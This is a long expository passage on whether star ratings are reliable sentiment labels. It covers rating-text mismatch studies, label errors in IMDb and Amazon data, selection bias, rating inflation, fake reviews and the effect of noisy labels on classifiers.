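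In *How well do ratings reflect sentiment?*, Biasetton and Salmaso (2026) scored the sentiment of Italian product reviews with a newer language model, trained on Italian text and fine-tuned with human annotations. They found that ratings and text generally agreed at the extremes and the neutral point but diverged at "mid-scale" ratings, presumably two and four stars. The agreement at the extremes matches the hotel results, but the neutral point looks more reliable than it did for apps. The methods could explain the difference. Biasetton and Salmaso compared ratings and sentiment scores with correspondence analysis, which maps how groups of reviews relate to one another, so three-star reviews could be close to "neutral" as a group even if many individual texts were not. Their model's average error was just under 0.62 points on a five-point scale, so it is hard to be sure about one-star differences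 in any single review.

*Fault of Our Stars*, the study of visitors' reviews from the previous section, reports a much higher figure than the one for hotels. The researchers used a classifier trained on tweets to label 16,156 English reviews of Sri Lankan attractions as positive, neutral or negative. The label differed from the class implied by the stars in 3,005 reviews (18.6%), which the researchers sorted into six patterns.

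| Text, according to the classifier | Stars | Name of the pattern | Share of mismatches | Share of all reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | 3 | Conservative Rater | 38.4% | 7.1% |
| neutral | 4–5 | Obligatory 5-Star | 28.3% | 5.3% |
| negative | 3 | Frustrated Neutral | 16.9% | 3.1% |
| negative | 4–5 | Polite Inflator | 7.3% | 1.4% |
| neutral | 1–2 | Harsh Deflator | 5.3% | 1.0% |
| positive | 1–2 | Punitive Rater | 3.7% | 0.7% |

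The names suggest motives, which the team inferred from the pattern without asking any reviewers. In 89% of the mismatches, either the stars or the text fell in the neutral class. Stars and text had opposite polarity in only about 2% of the collection, so most of the mismatch rate depends on which star ratings and classifier outputs count as "neutral".

The mismatch rate was 26.3% for museums and 12.8% for national parks, and the most prolific reviewers had more mismatches than novices. The team took such differences as evidence that mismatch is systematic. It may be, but the rate for museums would also be higher if the classifier made more mistakes on museum reviews. Models using venue, province, date, length and reviewer experience could barely predict which reviews would mismatch. They scored 0.58 to 0.61 on a measure where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect prediction gets 1. The team attributed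 this to the complexity of human judgement, but the scores would probably also be low if many of the mismatches were classifier mistakes.

### Separating wrong stars from classifier mistakes

The classifier in the Sri Lankan study was 83% accurate on 300 hand-labelled reviews. At that accuracy, it would disagree with even a perfect set of labels on about 17% of reviews, which is close to the 18.6% disagreement the study observed.

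A simple calculation shows how little room this could leave for wrong stars. Suppose there are only two classes. Let d be the true rate of rating-text mismatch and e the classifier's error rate. The classifier and the stars disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so if their errors are independent,

observed rate = d(1 − e) + (1 − d)e

and therefore

d = (observed rate − e) / (1 − 2e) = (0.186 − 0.17) / (1 − 0.34) ≈ 0.024

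On these assumptions, the true mismatch rate would be about 2.4%. This is an illustration, not a corrected estimate for Sri Lankan tourism, and it assumes that the hand labels are correct and the 300 reviews are representative. With a test that small, the classifier's real error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 21%. The formula gives a true mismatch rate of nearly 8% if the error rate is 13%, and a negative number if it is 21%, because the classifier's mistakes alone would then produce more disagreement than the study found.

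The study also had three classes, so the stars and the classifier can both be wrong about a text and still disagree. For example, the stars may imply "positive" while the classifier picks "neutral" for a negative text. If the errors are independent, this makes only a small difference, and d is between 1.9% and 2.4%.

Independence is the assumption that matters most, and it is doubtful. A text that mixes praise and complaints can lead its author to choose an odd rating and can also confuse a classifier. When both make the same mistake, they agree, and the mismatch disappears from the count. Let k be the classifier's error rate on just those reviews whose stars are wrong. For two classes,

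d = (observed rate − e) / (1 − 2k)

| Classifier's error rate where the stars are wrong (k) | True mismatch rate (d) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.6% |
| 17%, as if independent | 2.4% |
| 30% | 4.0% |
| 40% | 8.0% |
| 45% | 16.0% |

If every classifier mistake fell on a review with wrong stars, the true rate would be 35.6%. That is very unlikely, since the classifier would have to never misclassify a correctly rated review. But the observed figure is compatible with any true rate from 1.6% to 35.6%, and only people reading a sample of the reviews could narrow that range. The Sri Lankan team acknowledged that they had not checked their flagged reviews by hand and that some could be classifier errors.

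*What Users Think of Generative AI* used a later version of the same classifier to check app reviews. The classifier disagreed with the stars on 20.7% of all the reviews, close to the Sri Lankan result. But on the 279 reviews that both human readers had labelled, it disagreed with the final human label 24.7% of the time, while the two readers disagreed with each other on only 6.4%. The sample deliberately included many reviews from the difficult neutral class, so 24.7% probably overstates the classifier's error across the whole collection. Even so, the classifier's errors make it unsafe to treat 20.7% as the share of users who gave the wrong stars.

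The classifier also overused "neutral", giving that label to 89 of those reviews, compared with 41 in the human labels. If its earlier version did the same with tourism reviews, some of the "Obligatory 5-Star" cases would be praise from happy visitors that it mislabelled as neutral.

Classifier-based rates can be more reliable when the classifier has learned from readers' judgements of similar texts. Aralikatte and colleagues trained a neural network on their 8,600 re-rated app reviews and ran it on 82,234 more. It disagreed with the users' class on about 20%, with rates from 16% to 26% for different apps. The team then examined a random 760 reviews, of which the network had flagged 192, and judged 174 of those to be real mismatches, or 23% of the sample. The team was checking its own network, and the count doesn't include mismatches that the network missed. Even so, this audit makes their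 20% more believable than the similar Sri Lankan figure of 18.6%.

The same correction, with a 3% error rate, lowers the hotel figure from 5.9% to about 3.1%. The classifier's mistakes alone could account for all of the 3.0% disagreement on five-star hotel reviews. But its 97% accuracy was measured on unusually clear reviews, and it was probably less accurate on ordinary ones, so 3.1% may still be too high if the errors are independent.

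The overall rate of disagreement can be low even when the rate in one class is high. Later sections use two noise rates: μ, the chance that a truly positive text is labelled negative, and ν, the chance that a truly negative text is labelled positive. Correcting the hotel counts for a 3% classifier error gives μ ≈ 1% and ν ≈ 21%. Positive ratings outnumbered negative ones by almost ten to one, so if 2.5% of the positive labels were wrong, those reviews would make up about a fifth of the negative texts.

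The app reviews seem to show the same pattern. If the columns of Aralikatte and colleagues' table contain the users' ratings, as its layout suggests, μ is about 2% and ν about 15%, excluding reviews that either side called neutral. Both sets of figures rest on assumptions, but they give some reason to expect complaints with good ratings to be more common than praise with bad ones.

Older sentiment software is a poor basis for measuring mismatch, even in recent work. In *Beyond Stars*, Zuhir, Salim and colleagues (2025) used a large language model to extract opinions about app features, but they measured the gap between ratings and sentiment with VADER, a program that scores text from a list of words and some simple rules. They converted its scores to a five-star scale and subtracted the users' ratings. They called VADER a "conservative floor" but also noted that it predicts neutral too often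 for app reviews. If it gives three stars to an enthusiastic five-star review, the result is a two-star gap even though the user's rating matches the text. The measured gaps could therefore be too large as easily as too small.

### Label errors in the IMDb and Amazon collections

The studies so far mostly examined reviews that their own teams had gathered. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for label errors in ten widely used collections, including the IMDb test set and a set of Amazon reviews.

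They used classifiers to find likely errors and human readers to check them. A method called confident learning trains a classifier on the existing labels and uses it to predict the labels of reviews that it did not train on. For each class, the method calculates the classifier's average confidence in that class among reviews with that label. If the average for "positive" is 0.90 and the classifier gives a review labelled negative a 0.95 chance of being positive, the method treats that label as a likely error. It uses such cases to estimate how many labels are wrong, and flags that number of the most suspicious reviews. Five paid workers then read each flagged review that the team chose to check. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five supported it.

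| | IMDb test set | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 25,000 | 9,996,437 |
| Flagged | 1,310 | 533,249 |
| Checked by people | 1,310 | 1,000 |
| Label not supported | 725 | 732 |
| Majority agreed on a different label | 173 | 302 |
| Estimated error rate | 2.9% | 3.9% |

The Amazon figure covers an easier set of reviews than most projects use, because Northcutt and colleagues left out two-star and four-star reviews to avoid confusion with one-star and five-star ones. They said that including the two-star and four-star reviews could have inflated the error count.

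Workers agreed on the opposite label for only 173 of the flagged IMDb reviews, or 0.7% of the test set. The equivalent share for Amazon is about 1.6%. The other flagged reviews may well have been mixed or ambiguous, so the error rates of 2.9% for IMDb and 3.9% for Amazon are better understood as the share of labels that readers would not confirm than as the share that were backwards.

Both estimates are also lower bounds, because nobody checked the reviews that the method did not flag. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, experts examined a sample of unflagged items and judged 16% of them mislabelled, which raised the estimated error rate from 6% to nearly 20%. The same jump is unlikely for IMDb, because its film reviews have only two possible labels, while ImageNet's photographs have a thousand. But every 1% of errors among IMDb's 23,690 unflagged reviews would add almost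 a percentage point to its overall error rate.

Confident learning trains its classifier on the star ratings it is supposed to check, so it is better at finding unusual ratings than habits that many reviewers share, such as giving five stars despite a late parcel.

Northcutt and colleagues also asked whether wrong test labels could lead researchers to choose the wrong model. They tested this on two image collections, not reviews. Removing the errors from ImageNet left the ranking of 34 models largely unchanged. But on just the images with corrected labels, the ranking almost reversed, and the model that had best matched the original wrong labels fell from 1st to 29th. They calculated that the smaller ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 if the share of correctable errors rose from about 3% to 9%.

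The corresponding share for IMDb is only about 0.7%, so these results give no strong reason to distrust large differences between sentiment classifiers. Small differences are less trustworthy, because a gap of half a percentage point on IMDb is a net 125 reviews, fewer than the 173 with an agreed correction. The lowest two-class error that Zhang and colleagues reported on Amazon reviews was 4.93%, not much larger than the estimated 3.9% of doubtful labels, although the two collections differ.

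Studies that use large language models to relabel star-rated reviews are hard to find. The closest is *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025), which covers tweets. Its team relabelled them using context about the user and compared three language models' scores on the old and new labels. For stance detection, which asks whether someone supports or opposes something, GPT-4o matched 87.6% of the new labels and 64.8% of the old ones. On the original sentiment labels, the three models scored between 77% and 78%. The results suggest that labels can change a good deal once the annotator knows more about the writer. They can't supply a mismatch rate for stars, though, because the added context brings labels closer to the writer's view, while text sentiment depends on the words alone.

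Researchers continue to build new datasets from ratings. *A Durability and Cross-Language Transfer Benchmark for a Validated Teaching-Feedback Classification Protocol* (2026) takes 45,000 sentiment labels from RateMyProfessor, where students rate their teachers, using the familiar cut-offs. According to its appendix, such labels are "consistent by construction", and this is not a check of their quality. A rule that labels every four-star review "positive" does so even when the text is a complaint. The team therefore used a separate dataset with human labels for validation.

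### The range by domain and number of classes

The table lists the rates with some human check and the two large classifier-based estimates. "Opposite" means one judgement was positive and the other negative.

| Domain | Two classes, or opposite polarity only | Three classes | Finer scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films (IMDb) | at most about 5% opposite (Borgholt and colleagues); at least 2.9% unconfirmed, 0.7% with an agreed correction (Northcutt and colleagues) | no figure | about 20% more than one point off, on a 10-point scale (Borgholt and colleagues) |
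| Apps | 5.7% opposite; 6.4% once three-star reviews are dropped (Aralikatte and colleagues) | 20% (Aralikatte and colleagues) | 39% on five stars (Aralikatte and colleagues) |
| Amazon products | no figure | at least 3.9% unconfirmed, using only 1, 3 and 5 stars (Northcutt and colleagues) | no figure |
| Hotels | 5.9% observed, about 3% after the illustrative correction (Fazzolari and colleagues) | no figure | no figure |
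| Tourist attractions | about 2% opposite, unchecked (*Fault of Our Stars*) | 18.6% observed, true rate unclear (*Fault of Our Stars*) | no figure |

For two-class labels, a reasonable estimate is that 1% to 7% are the opposite of what the text expresses, with app reviews at the upper end. Readers would fail to confirm a larger share, about 15% in the app data, because some four-star and two-star reviews read as neutral.

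With three classes, one label in five may be wrong, but only the app study supports that figure with human readers. The Sri Lankan rate is too uncertain to confirm it independently. With five classes, the 39% rate for apps is the only direct measurement here, and strict guidelines raised it. Applying it to Yelp or Amazon would be risky because reviews there are often longer and people rate different things. None of these studies had people blindly re-rate a large random sample from the Yelp and Amazon collections that Zhang and colleagues released, so the five-class error rate of those labels is unknown.

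## Who posts ratings, and how platforms shift the scores

A sentiment dataset can mislead even if every star rating in it matches its text. Most people who buy a product never review it, and those who do may differ from those who don't. This can cause selection bias, the distortion that arises when the people and texts in a dataset differ from those missing from it. Checking each label against its text won't reveal this bias, because the check covers only the reviews in the dataset.

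How much this self-selection matters depends on what the model is for. A company that wants to sort next month's Amazon reviews can train on last month's, since the same kinds of people will probably post both. It is harder to use reviews to train a model for analysing survey answers from all of a company's customers, because the reviews come only from customers who chose to post.

### The J-shaped distribution

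For *Why do Online Product Reviews have a J-shaped Distribution?*, Hu, Pavlou and Zhang (2007) collected about 4.25 million Amazon reviews of books, DVDs and videos in 2005. The average rating was between 3.99 and 4.19 stars in each category, and at least 72% of reviews gave four or five stars. The distribution is roughly J-shaped, with a small peak at one star, a dip in the middle and a large peak at five.

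The paper also reports that over half of reviews gave five stars, 20% gave one star, and 10% gave each rating in between. Those rounded shares would put only about 60% of reviews at four or five stars, which doesn't fit the paper's other figures, so the true one-star share was probably below 20%.

Hu and colleagues found the J in individual products with more than 2,000 reviews, and also among products that averaged three stars, so it isn't only a result of mixing good products with bad ones in the chart. An average of three stars therefore usually meant that buyers disagreed rather than that they all found the product middling.

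The team also reported that the ratings for 90% of products failed a statistical test for having a single peak. That figure is less convincing because the test assumes a continuous scale, and ratings that can take only five values may fail it even when they have one peak. The test rejected a single peak for most products with an average near five stars, even though such a high average leaves little room for a second peak. A simpler and more persuasive finding is that, among products with at least 20 reviews, over 90% in each category had more five-star than one-star reviews.

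Hu and colleagues preferred to explain the high average and the shortage of middling ratings by two kinds of selection, rather than by people really loving or hating most things or exaggerating in their reviews. Selective purchase raises the average because people mostly buy what they expect to like. Someone who hates jazz won't buy a jazz record, so the record's reviewers like it more than the public would. Selective posting leaves few ratings in the middle of the scale because buyers with strong feelings write reviews to "brag or moan", while those who found the product acceptable don't bother.

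To test this, the team gave 66 students a CD, *Mr. A-Z*, and asked them to listen to it and rate it on a website that resembled Amazon's, and 60 of them did.

| | Students asked to rate the CD | Amazon reviewers of the same CD |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 3.12 | 3.54 |
| Five stars | 3% | almost half |
| One star | 7% | 17% |
| Two to four stars | about 90% | under 40% |

The students' ratings of the CD formed a single hump. If most listeners had loved or hated it, the ratings should have formed a J too. The more strongly students felt about their rating, the more willing they said they would be to post it on Amazon (a correlation of 0.62).

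The experiment covered one CD, and 3% of 60 students is two people. It also can't separate the effects of selective purchase and selective posting, because the students had neither chosen the CD nor volunteered a review. The team suggested a follow-up that asks actual buyers to rate the CD, which would remove selective posting but keep selective purchase. Some students may also have given middling scores because they didn't much care about a CD they were given.

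Hu and colleagues also wrote a model in which every reviewer is honest. Person i's enjoyment of a product is

u_i = q + v_i

where q is the product's quality and v_i is a normally distributed difference in taste. People buy the product if u_i is above its price, and buyers post if u_i is below a lower cut-off or above an upper one. Their posted rating is exactly u_i. Even so, the average rating usually differs from q. Selective purchase always pushes it up, while the missing middle can push it either way, so the average is right only if the two effects happen to cancel.

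The model assumes that buyers know in advance how much they will enjoy the product, so even those who complain must have expected to get their money's worth. But real one-star reviews often come from buyers who expected something better.

### Comparing platforms

If selective posting causes the extremes, ratings should be more extreme on platforms where people review only a few of the things they buy. *The polarity of online reviews* (Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl, 2020) compared more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms. On most platforms, ratings were concentrated at the ends of the scale, with far more at the positive end, but how concentrated they were varied with how selective the platform's reviewers were.

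The team also used survey data. According to a Columbia Business School summary, people with favourable opinions were much more likely to post than those with moderate or negative ones. The researchers suggested that people who review many products are less selective, so their ratings represent customers' preferences better.

Platforms differ in what they sell and who uses them, so comparing them can't prove that selective posting causes extreme ratings. Changing who posts tests this more directly. Karaman (2020), in *Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions*, found that asking customers for reviews made the ratings less extreme and more representative, as expected if the missing reviews were mostly moderate.

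Selective purchase can also change over a product's life. Li and Hitt (2007), in *Self Selection and Information Role of Online Product Reviews*, considered what happens when early buyers have different preferences from later ones. For example, fans buy a band's new album on release day, and people with milder feelings may buy it a year later in a sale. A dataset that keeps only the first few reviews of each product could therefore contain too many reviews by fans. The film study by Rocklage and colleagues could have this problem, because it used the first 30 user reviews of each film.

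### A thousand buyers

Selective posting can distort a dataset while barely changing its average. Suppose 1,000 people buy a kettle, and each would give an honest rating if asked.

| Rating the buyer would give | Buyers | Share who post | Reviews posted | Share of buyers | Share of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 20% | 10 | 5% | 16% |
| 2 | 100 | 5% | 5 | 10% | 8% |
| 3 | 200 | 2% | 4 | 20% | 7% |
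| 4 | 400 | 3% | 12 | 40% | 20% |
| 5 | 250 | 12% | 30 | 25% | 49% |
| All | 1,000 | 6.1% | 61 | 100% | 100% |

The 61 reviews average 3.77 stars, and all 1,000 buyers would average 3.70. But five-star ratings make up 49% of the reviews and only 25% of buyers' opinions, and one-star ratings are three times as common in the reviews as among all buyers. The averages are close because the extra one-star reviews offset most of the effect of the extra five-star ones, so a seller who compared only the averages could wrongly conclude that the reviewers were typical.

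The usual two-class rule, which drops three-star reviews, hides some of this distortion. Among buyers with a positive or negative opinion, 81% are positive, compared with 74% of the remaining reviews. The mix of ratings within each class changes more. Five-star opinions make up 38% of positive opinions among buyers but 71% of positive reviews, and one-star opinions make up 33% of negative opinions but 67% of negative reviews. A classifier would therefore learn both classes mostly from five-star and one-star reviews, with few examples of the milder language that most customers would use.

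### When reweighting can repair the data

Let x be the text that a buyer would write and r the rating that goes with it. In the simplest case, the chance of posting depends only on the rating, and g(r) is the posting rate for rating r. Then

P(x | r, posted) = P(x | r)

P(r | x, posted) ∝ P(r | x) × g(r)

The first equation means that the posted four-star reviews are a fair sample of what all four-star buyers would have written. The second means that a model trained on the reviews will predict heavily posted ratings too often, because those ratings make up a larger share of the reviews than they would if every buyer posted.

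Reweighting can correct those proportions. If each review counts 1/g(r) times, a one-star kettle review counts 5 times and a three-star review 50 times, and the totals return to 50, 100, 200, 400 and 250. The estimate of the average becomes less precise, because four reviews now represent 200 three-star buyers. By a standard formula, the 61 weighted reviews give an estimate about as precise as 36 equally weighted ones. The seller also needs to know the posting rates. From sales records, the seller could work out that 6.1% of buyers posted, but not how that rate differed between happy and unhappy buyers.

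Reweighting by rating isn't enough if posting also depends on what people would write. With g(r, x) as the posting rate for a buyer with rating r and text x,

P(x | r, posted) = P(x | r) × g(r, x) / g(r)

where g(r) is now the average posting rate for that rating. The posted four-star texts are no longer a fair sample of what four-star buyers would have written.

Suppose half of the 400 four-star buyers would write "Good, but the lid sticks" and the other half would write "Lovely kettle". The first group has something useful to tell other shoppers, so 5% of them post, compared with 1% of the second. That gives 10 four-star reviews that mention the lid and 2 that don't, and the overall posting rate for four-star buyers is still 3%. Half of the 200 three-star buyers would also write the sentence about the lid, and they post at the usual 2%, which adds 2 three-star reviews with the same text.

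| | Four-star share of the people who write about the lid |
|---|---|
| All buyers | 67% |
| Posted reviews | 83% |
| Posted reviews, reweighted by rating | 77% |

Every rating is honest, and the reweighted totals for each star are right, but the model still learns the wrong probability for that sentence. Correcting that probability would require knowing how often buyers post for each combination of rating and text. The posted reviews can't supply those rates because they don't show what the other 939 buyers would have written.

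Research on hotels suggests that this kind of selection happens in practice. Filippas and colleagues describe a study by Proserpio and Zervas, who found that hotels received fewer but longer negative reviews after managers began replying to them. Proserpio and Zervas argued that dissatisfied guests became less willing to post short complaints they couldn't defend. If so, managers' replies change both which negative texts reach the dataset and how many. Other researchers have argued that replies encourage negative reviews because guests think someone will read them, so the direction of the effect is disputed.

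Balancing the classes, as Zhang and LeCun did with the Amazon data, solves neither problem. A balanced sample of the kettle reviews would have 15 negative and 15 positive texts, which doesn't match the proportions among buyers, and the texts would still be mostly raves and rants. The sample would also contain nothing from people who never post. Someone who has never reviewed anything may write quite differently from someone who has reviewed 400 products, even when both would give four stars.

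Limiting the number of reviews per author, as Pang and colleagues did, stops a few people's writing habits from dominating. But if frequent reviewers are less selective about what they review, as Schoenmueller and colleagues suggested, a strict limit also removes some of the more representative ratings.

### Earlier votes influence later ones

Platforms can also change the scores people give. Many sites show earlier ratings before asking for a new one, which makes it hard to tell whether a product has high ratings because it is good or because high early ratings influenced later reviewers.

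Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor separated these possibilities in a randomised experiment published in 2013. For five months they worked with a news site similar to Reddit, where users vote comments up or down. According to MIT News, they randomly manipulated the scores of 101,281 comments, so any later difference in votes had to come from the scores rather than the quality of the comments.

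The next person to see a comment with an artificially raised score was 32% more likely to vote it up (a 5% chance would become 6.6%, for example). These comments ended with average scores 25% higher than those of comments whose scores were left alone. Artificial down-votes had no such lasting effect, because they attracted both some further down-votes and corrective up-votes from other users, which cancelled out.

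Positive votes attracted more positive votes in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, "fun" or general news. Duncan Watts, who had earlier researched social influence, suggested to MIT News that users may have corrected the negative votes because the site was generally friendly. On a harsher site, a bad early score might last longer.

A raised score could have attracted more positive people to vote, or it could have made the same people more positive. According to Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, the team tracked users over time and recorded when they abstained as well as how they voted. The treatments increased voting, but the team found little evidence that they attracted a different type of voter. The proportion of up-votes changed within groups of similar users, so at least part of the effect came from people changing their opinions.

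The experiment gives strong evidence that visible scores affect later ones, but a vote on a comment is a reader label, while a product review's star rating is an author label. The effect could be much larger or smaller on Amazon or Yelp. It is also unclear how much this influence would reduce the accuracy of star ratings as sentiment labels. A diner who sees an average of 4.7 may enjoy the meal more and write a warmer review, in which case the stars and text still match. Or the diner may write the same lukewarm review and add a star to fit in. The voters wrote no text, so the experiment can't distinguish these cases.

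If diners do add a star to fit in, the errors in a restaurant's reviews will all run in the same direction. A thousand reviews of one popular restaurant would then be much weaker evidence about language than one review each of a thousand restaurants, because the errors wouldn't average out.

### Scores that rise faster than the text

Filippas and colleagues studied an online marketplace where employers hire people for remote work such as programming and data entry. Five-star ratings grew from 33% of all ratings at the start of 2007 to 85% in May 2016, and the average rating rose from 3.74 to 4.85. Selective posting probably explains little of this increase, because about 82% of eligible employers left feedback over the platform's history.

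To check whether scores had risen because workers had become better, the team compared the public scores with employers' answers to a private question, "Would you hire this freelancer again, if you had a similar project?" About 15% of employers answered "probably not" or "definitely not", but fewer than 4% gave three stars or less in public during the same period. Of those who answered "definitely not", 28.4% publicly gave about four stars or more. Over nine months, the private scores fell while the public scores for the same jobs rose slightly, so growing satisfaction can't explain that rise.

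The private scores began to rise after the platform published them. Employers' reluctance to harm workers was a more likely cause than fear of retaliation, because the platform released only averages over several jobs, so workers usually couldn't tell which employer had given a bad score. The sentiment of employers' written comments changed little while the scores rose.

The team used the same idea to measure inflation over a longer period. They trained a model to predict scores from written feedback early in the platform's history, then applied it to later feedback:

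inflation = average score given − average score predicted from the text

If the workers had improved and employers had kept the same standards, the comments would have become more positive and the predicted scores would have risen along with the actual ones. The predicted scores rose much less, and the team attributed more than half of a six-year increase to inflation. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

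Employers could also have started using "terrible" more loosely, which would produce the same change without any inflation. That objection doesn't apply to the private scores, which also suggest inflation. If written feedback had also become too generous, the method would underestimate the inflation.

For a sentiment model, this is more damaging than selection by rating. Under the common rule that one and two stars are negative, an average of 2.4 means that at least some of the "terrible" reviews from 2015 scored too high to count as negative. A model trained on both periods would learn a compromise between two standards. Reweighting the ratings wouldn't fix this, because the same text now goes with a different score.

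Filippas and colleagues found rising averages in four other marketplaces too, including one for home rentals. In all of them, people rated other people or their services. The team expected less inflation on sites such as Amazon and Yelp, where a low score feels less personal, and noted that ratings there are more spread out. They also cited research that found the average Amazon review becoming more negative over time, so any drift in the Amazon training data could be downward.

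### Bought reviews

Some reviewers post opinions they never held. Amazon sellers buy reviews through large private groups on Facebook and other sites. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) uses hand-collected data on these groups and tracks the products' reviews, ratings, sales ranks, advertising and prices on Amazon. Sellers bought reviews for many kinds of products, including some that already had high ratings and plenty of reviews.

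After sellers bought reviews, their products' average rating and number of reviews rose temporarily. The sellers might also have been advertising more at the time, so a rise in sales alone wouldn't prove that the reviews had worked. The researchers therefore used a sharp but temporary change in Amazon's policy to isolate the effect of manipulated ratings, and found that the manipulation increased sales substantially. Amazon eventually deleted about half of the reviews of the products in the study, after an average of more than 100 days. A training set of downloaded reviews may therefore include many that Amazon will later remove.

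These reviews probably distort the mix of texts more than the labels. If a seller pays for five stars and a paragraph of praise, "positive" is the correct label for the paragraph, even if the writer never used the product. The methods for counting mismatches between ratings and text would not flag it. The AliExpress buyers who gave five stars in exchange for coupons caused the opposite problem, because their text was sincere but its label was wrong.

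Paid positive reviews make five-star ratings more common, and a classifier trained on them learns how paid reviewers write. Fake reviews can also be negative. According to Filippas and colleagues, Luca and Zervas examined restaurant reviews that Yelp's filter had marked as suspicious and found that restaurants used fake reviews both to improve their own reputations and to harm competitors.

Language models could make the effect on texts worse. If a seller uses one to write 200 five-star reviews, the texts will match their stars but may repeat many of the same phrases. A classifier trained on them would learn that these phrases are common among satisfied customers, even though no customer wrote them.

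## What wrong labels do to a sentiment classifier

A classifier learns from thousands of reviews, so a single wrong star rating does almost no harm. A few hundred wrong ratings can do a lot of harm if they are all on the same kind of review. The damage therefore depends on which reviews are mislabeled as well as how many.

### Three kinds of label error

Equal random flips give every review the same chance of a wrong label, regardless of its text. If a faulty script swaps one label in ten at random, "Lovely kettle" is as likely to be labeled negative as "The lid snapped off" is to be labeled positive.

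With class-dependent flips, the chance of an error depends only on whether the text is truly positive or negative. Suppose reviewers give four stars to one complaint in five but always rate praise correctly. In the notation introduced earlier, μ = 0 for truly positive texts and ν = 0.20 for truly negative ones. A complaint about the lid is then as likely to get a good rating as a complaint about the price.

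With text-dependent flips, the chance that a label is wrong depends on what the review says. Buyers who write "Nine days late" may often give five stars because they are rating the kettle, while buyers who write "The lid snapped off" hardly ever do. Both texts are complaints, but the label on the first is much less reliable.

*Deep Learning Classification With Noisy Labels* (2020) calls these three models "noise completely at random", "noise at random" and "noise not at random". Many researchers call the text-dependent kind "instance-dependent", where an instance is a single item in the dataset. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) treats instance-dependent noise as the most realistic model of annotators' mistakes.

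Accidental taps and upside-down readings of the scale probably come closest to equal random flips. The app user who called Instagram the best in the world and gave it one star may have misread the scale this way. Politeness and coupons cause errors in only one direction, by putting good ratings on complaints. The rough estimates for hotels (μ ≈ 1%, ν ≈ 21%) and apps fit that pattern.

But it is hard to think of a cause of label errors that affects all complaints equally. Coupons reach only customers of sellers who offer them. Employers who called a freelancer's work "terrible" gave it a higher score in 2015 than in 2008, so the error rate for reviews with that word changed over time. Mixed hotel reviews seem to have less reliable labels than one-sided ones. Most errors in star labels are therefore text-dependent to some degree. The class-dependent model is still a good starting point because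 it has an exact solution.

### The noisy-label formula

Let η be the true chance that a text is positive, which one can picture as the share of careful readers who would call it positive. A classifier trained on stars never sees η. It learns the chance that the label is positive, and a positive label can come about in two ways. Either the text is positive and keeps its label, which has probability η(1 − μ), or the text is negative and its label flips, which has probability (1 − η)ν. Adding the two gives

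P(label positive) = η(1 − μ) + (1 − η)ν = (1 − μ − ν)η + ν

Suppose μ = 0.20 and ν = 0.05, and nine in ten readers would call a certain hotel review positive. The chance that the review is labeled positive is then 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.05 = 0.725. That chance is only 0.80 for a review that every reader would call positive, because a fifth of such reviews are mislabeled, and it is 0.05 for a review that no reader would call positive.

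The cut-off moves too. A classifier that answers "positive" when the label is more likely than not to be positive requires (1 − μ − ν)η + ν > 0.5, which means

η > (0.5 − ν) / (1 − μ − ν) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.60

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues derive the same expression in *Learning with Noisy Labels*. The classifier now labels a review negative even if 55% of readers would call it positive. If the two error rates are equal, the cut-off stays at 0.50 because their effects on it cancel.

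Unlike the worked example, star ratings seem to produce more wrong labels on complaints than on praise. With the hotel estimates, the cut-off falls to (0.5 − 0.21) / 0.78 ≈ 0.37, so a review that only 40% of readers would call positive is classified as positive. Only texts between 0.37 and 0.50 change class. If most reviews are plainly positive or plainly negative, a classifier trained with 21% of complaints mislabelled can therefore still sort nearly all reviews correctly, provided that the error rate is the same for every complaint.

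### Ranking and confidence

Some projects need to rank reviews, for instance to send the angriest ones to a manager first. Constant error rates leave the order alone. For two texts with true chances η₁ and η₂, the difference between their label chances is

(1 − μ − ν)(η₁ − η₂)

which has the same sign as η₁ − η₂ as long as μ + ν is below 1. (At exactly 1 the labels carry no information, and above 1 they point the wrong way.) *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), a paper on sorting signals in gamma-ray astronomy, draws the practical conclusion. Ideal scorers learned from clean and from noisy labels have the same ROC curve, which plots how many positives a scorer catches against how many false alarms it raises. The only remaining problem is where to put the cut-off.

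Constant rates do distort how far apart the texts are. Log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), are a common scale for a classifier's confidence, with 0 for an even chance and larger numbers for greater certainty. With μ = 0.20 and ν = 0.05:

| True chance η | Chance of a positive label | True log odds | Log odds learned from the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.058 | −4.60 | −2.80 |
| 0.10 | 0.125 | −2.20 | −1.95 |
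| 0.50 | 0.425 | 0.00 | −0.30 |
| 0.60 | 0.500 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.725 | 2.20 | 0.97 |
| 0.99 | 0.793 | 4.60 | 1.34 |

The true gap between the last two rows is 2.40, but the labels shrink it to 0.37. A classifier trained on these labels would still score the glowing review higher than the merely good one, but only slightly.

Text-dependent rates can change the order itself. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove that the formula still holds when μ and ν vary with the text. Take two invented kettle reviews:

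| Review | η | μ | ν | Chance of a positive label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nine days late and nobody apologised. The kettle is fine." | 0.20 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| "It boils, but slowly, and the lid sticks a bit." | 0.40 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.43 |

Readers would find the first review more negative, but a classifier that learned the labels perfectly would rank it as more positive and put it on the wrong side of 50%. This happens even though μ + ν is well below 1 for both texts, a condition that worked as a safeguard when the rates were constant.

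Menon and colleagues found two conditions that limit the damage. If μ and ν are equal for each text (though they may differ from one text to another) and stay below one half, every text keeps its correct side of the 50% line. Writing f for the shared rate,

P(label positive) − 0.5 = (1 − 2f)(η − 0.5)

so the sign can't change, although the ranking still can. This is little comfort for star ratings, which seem to err mostly in one direction.

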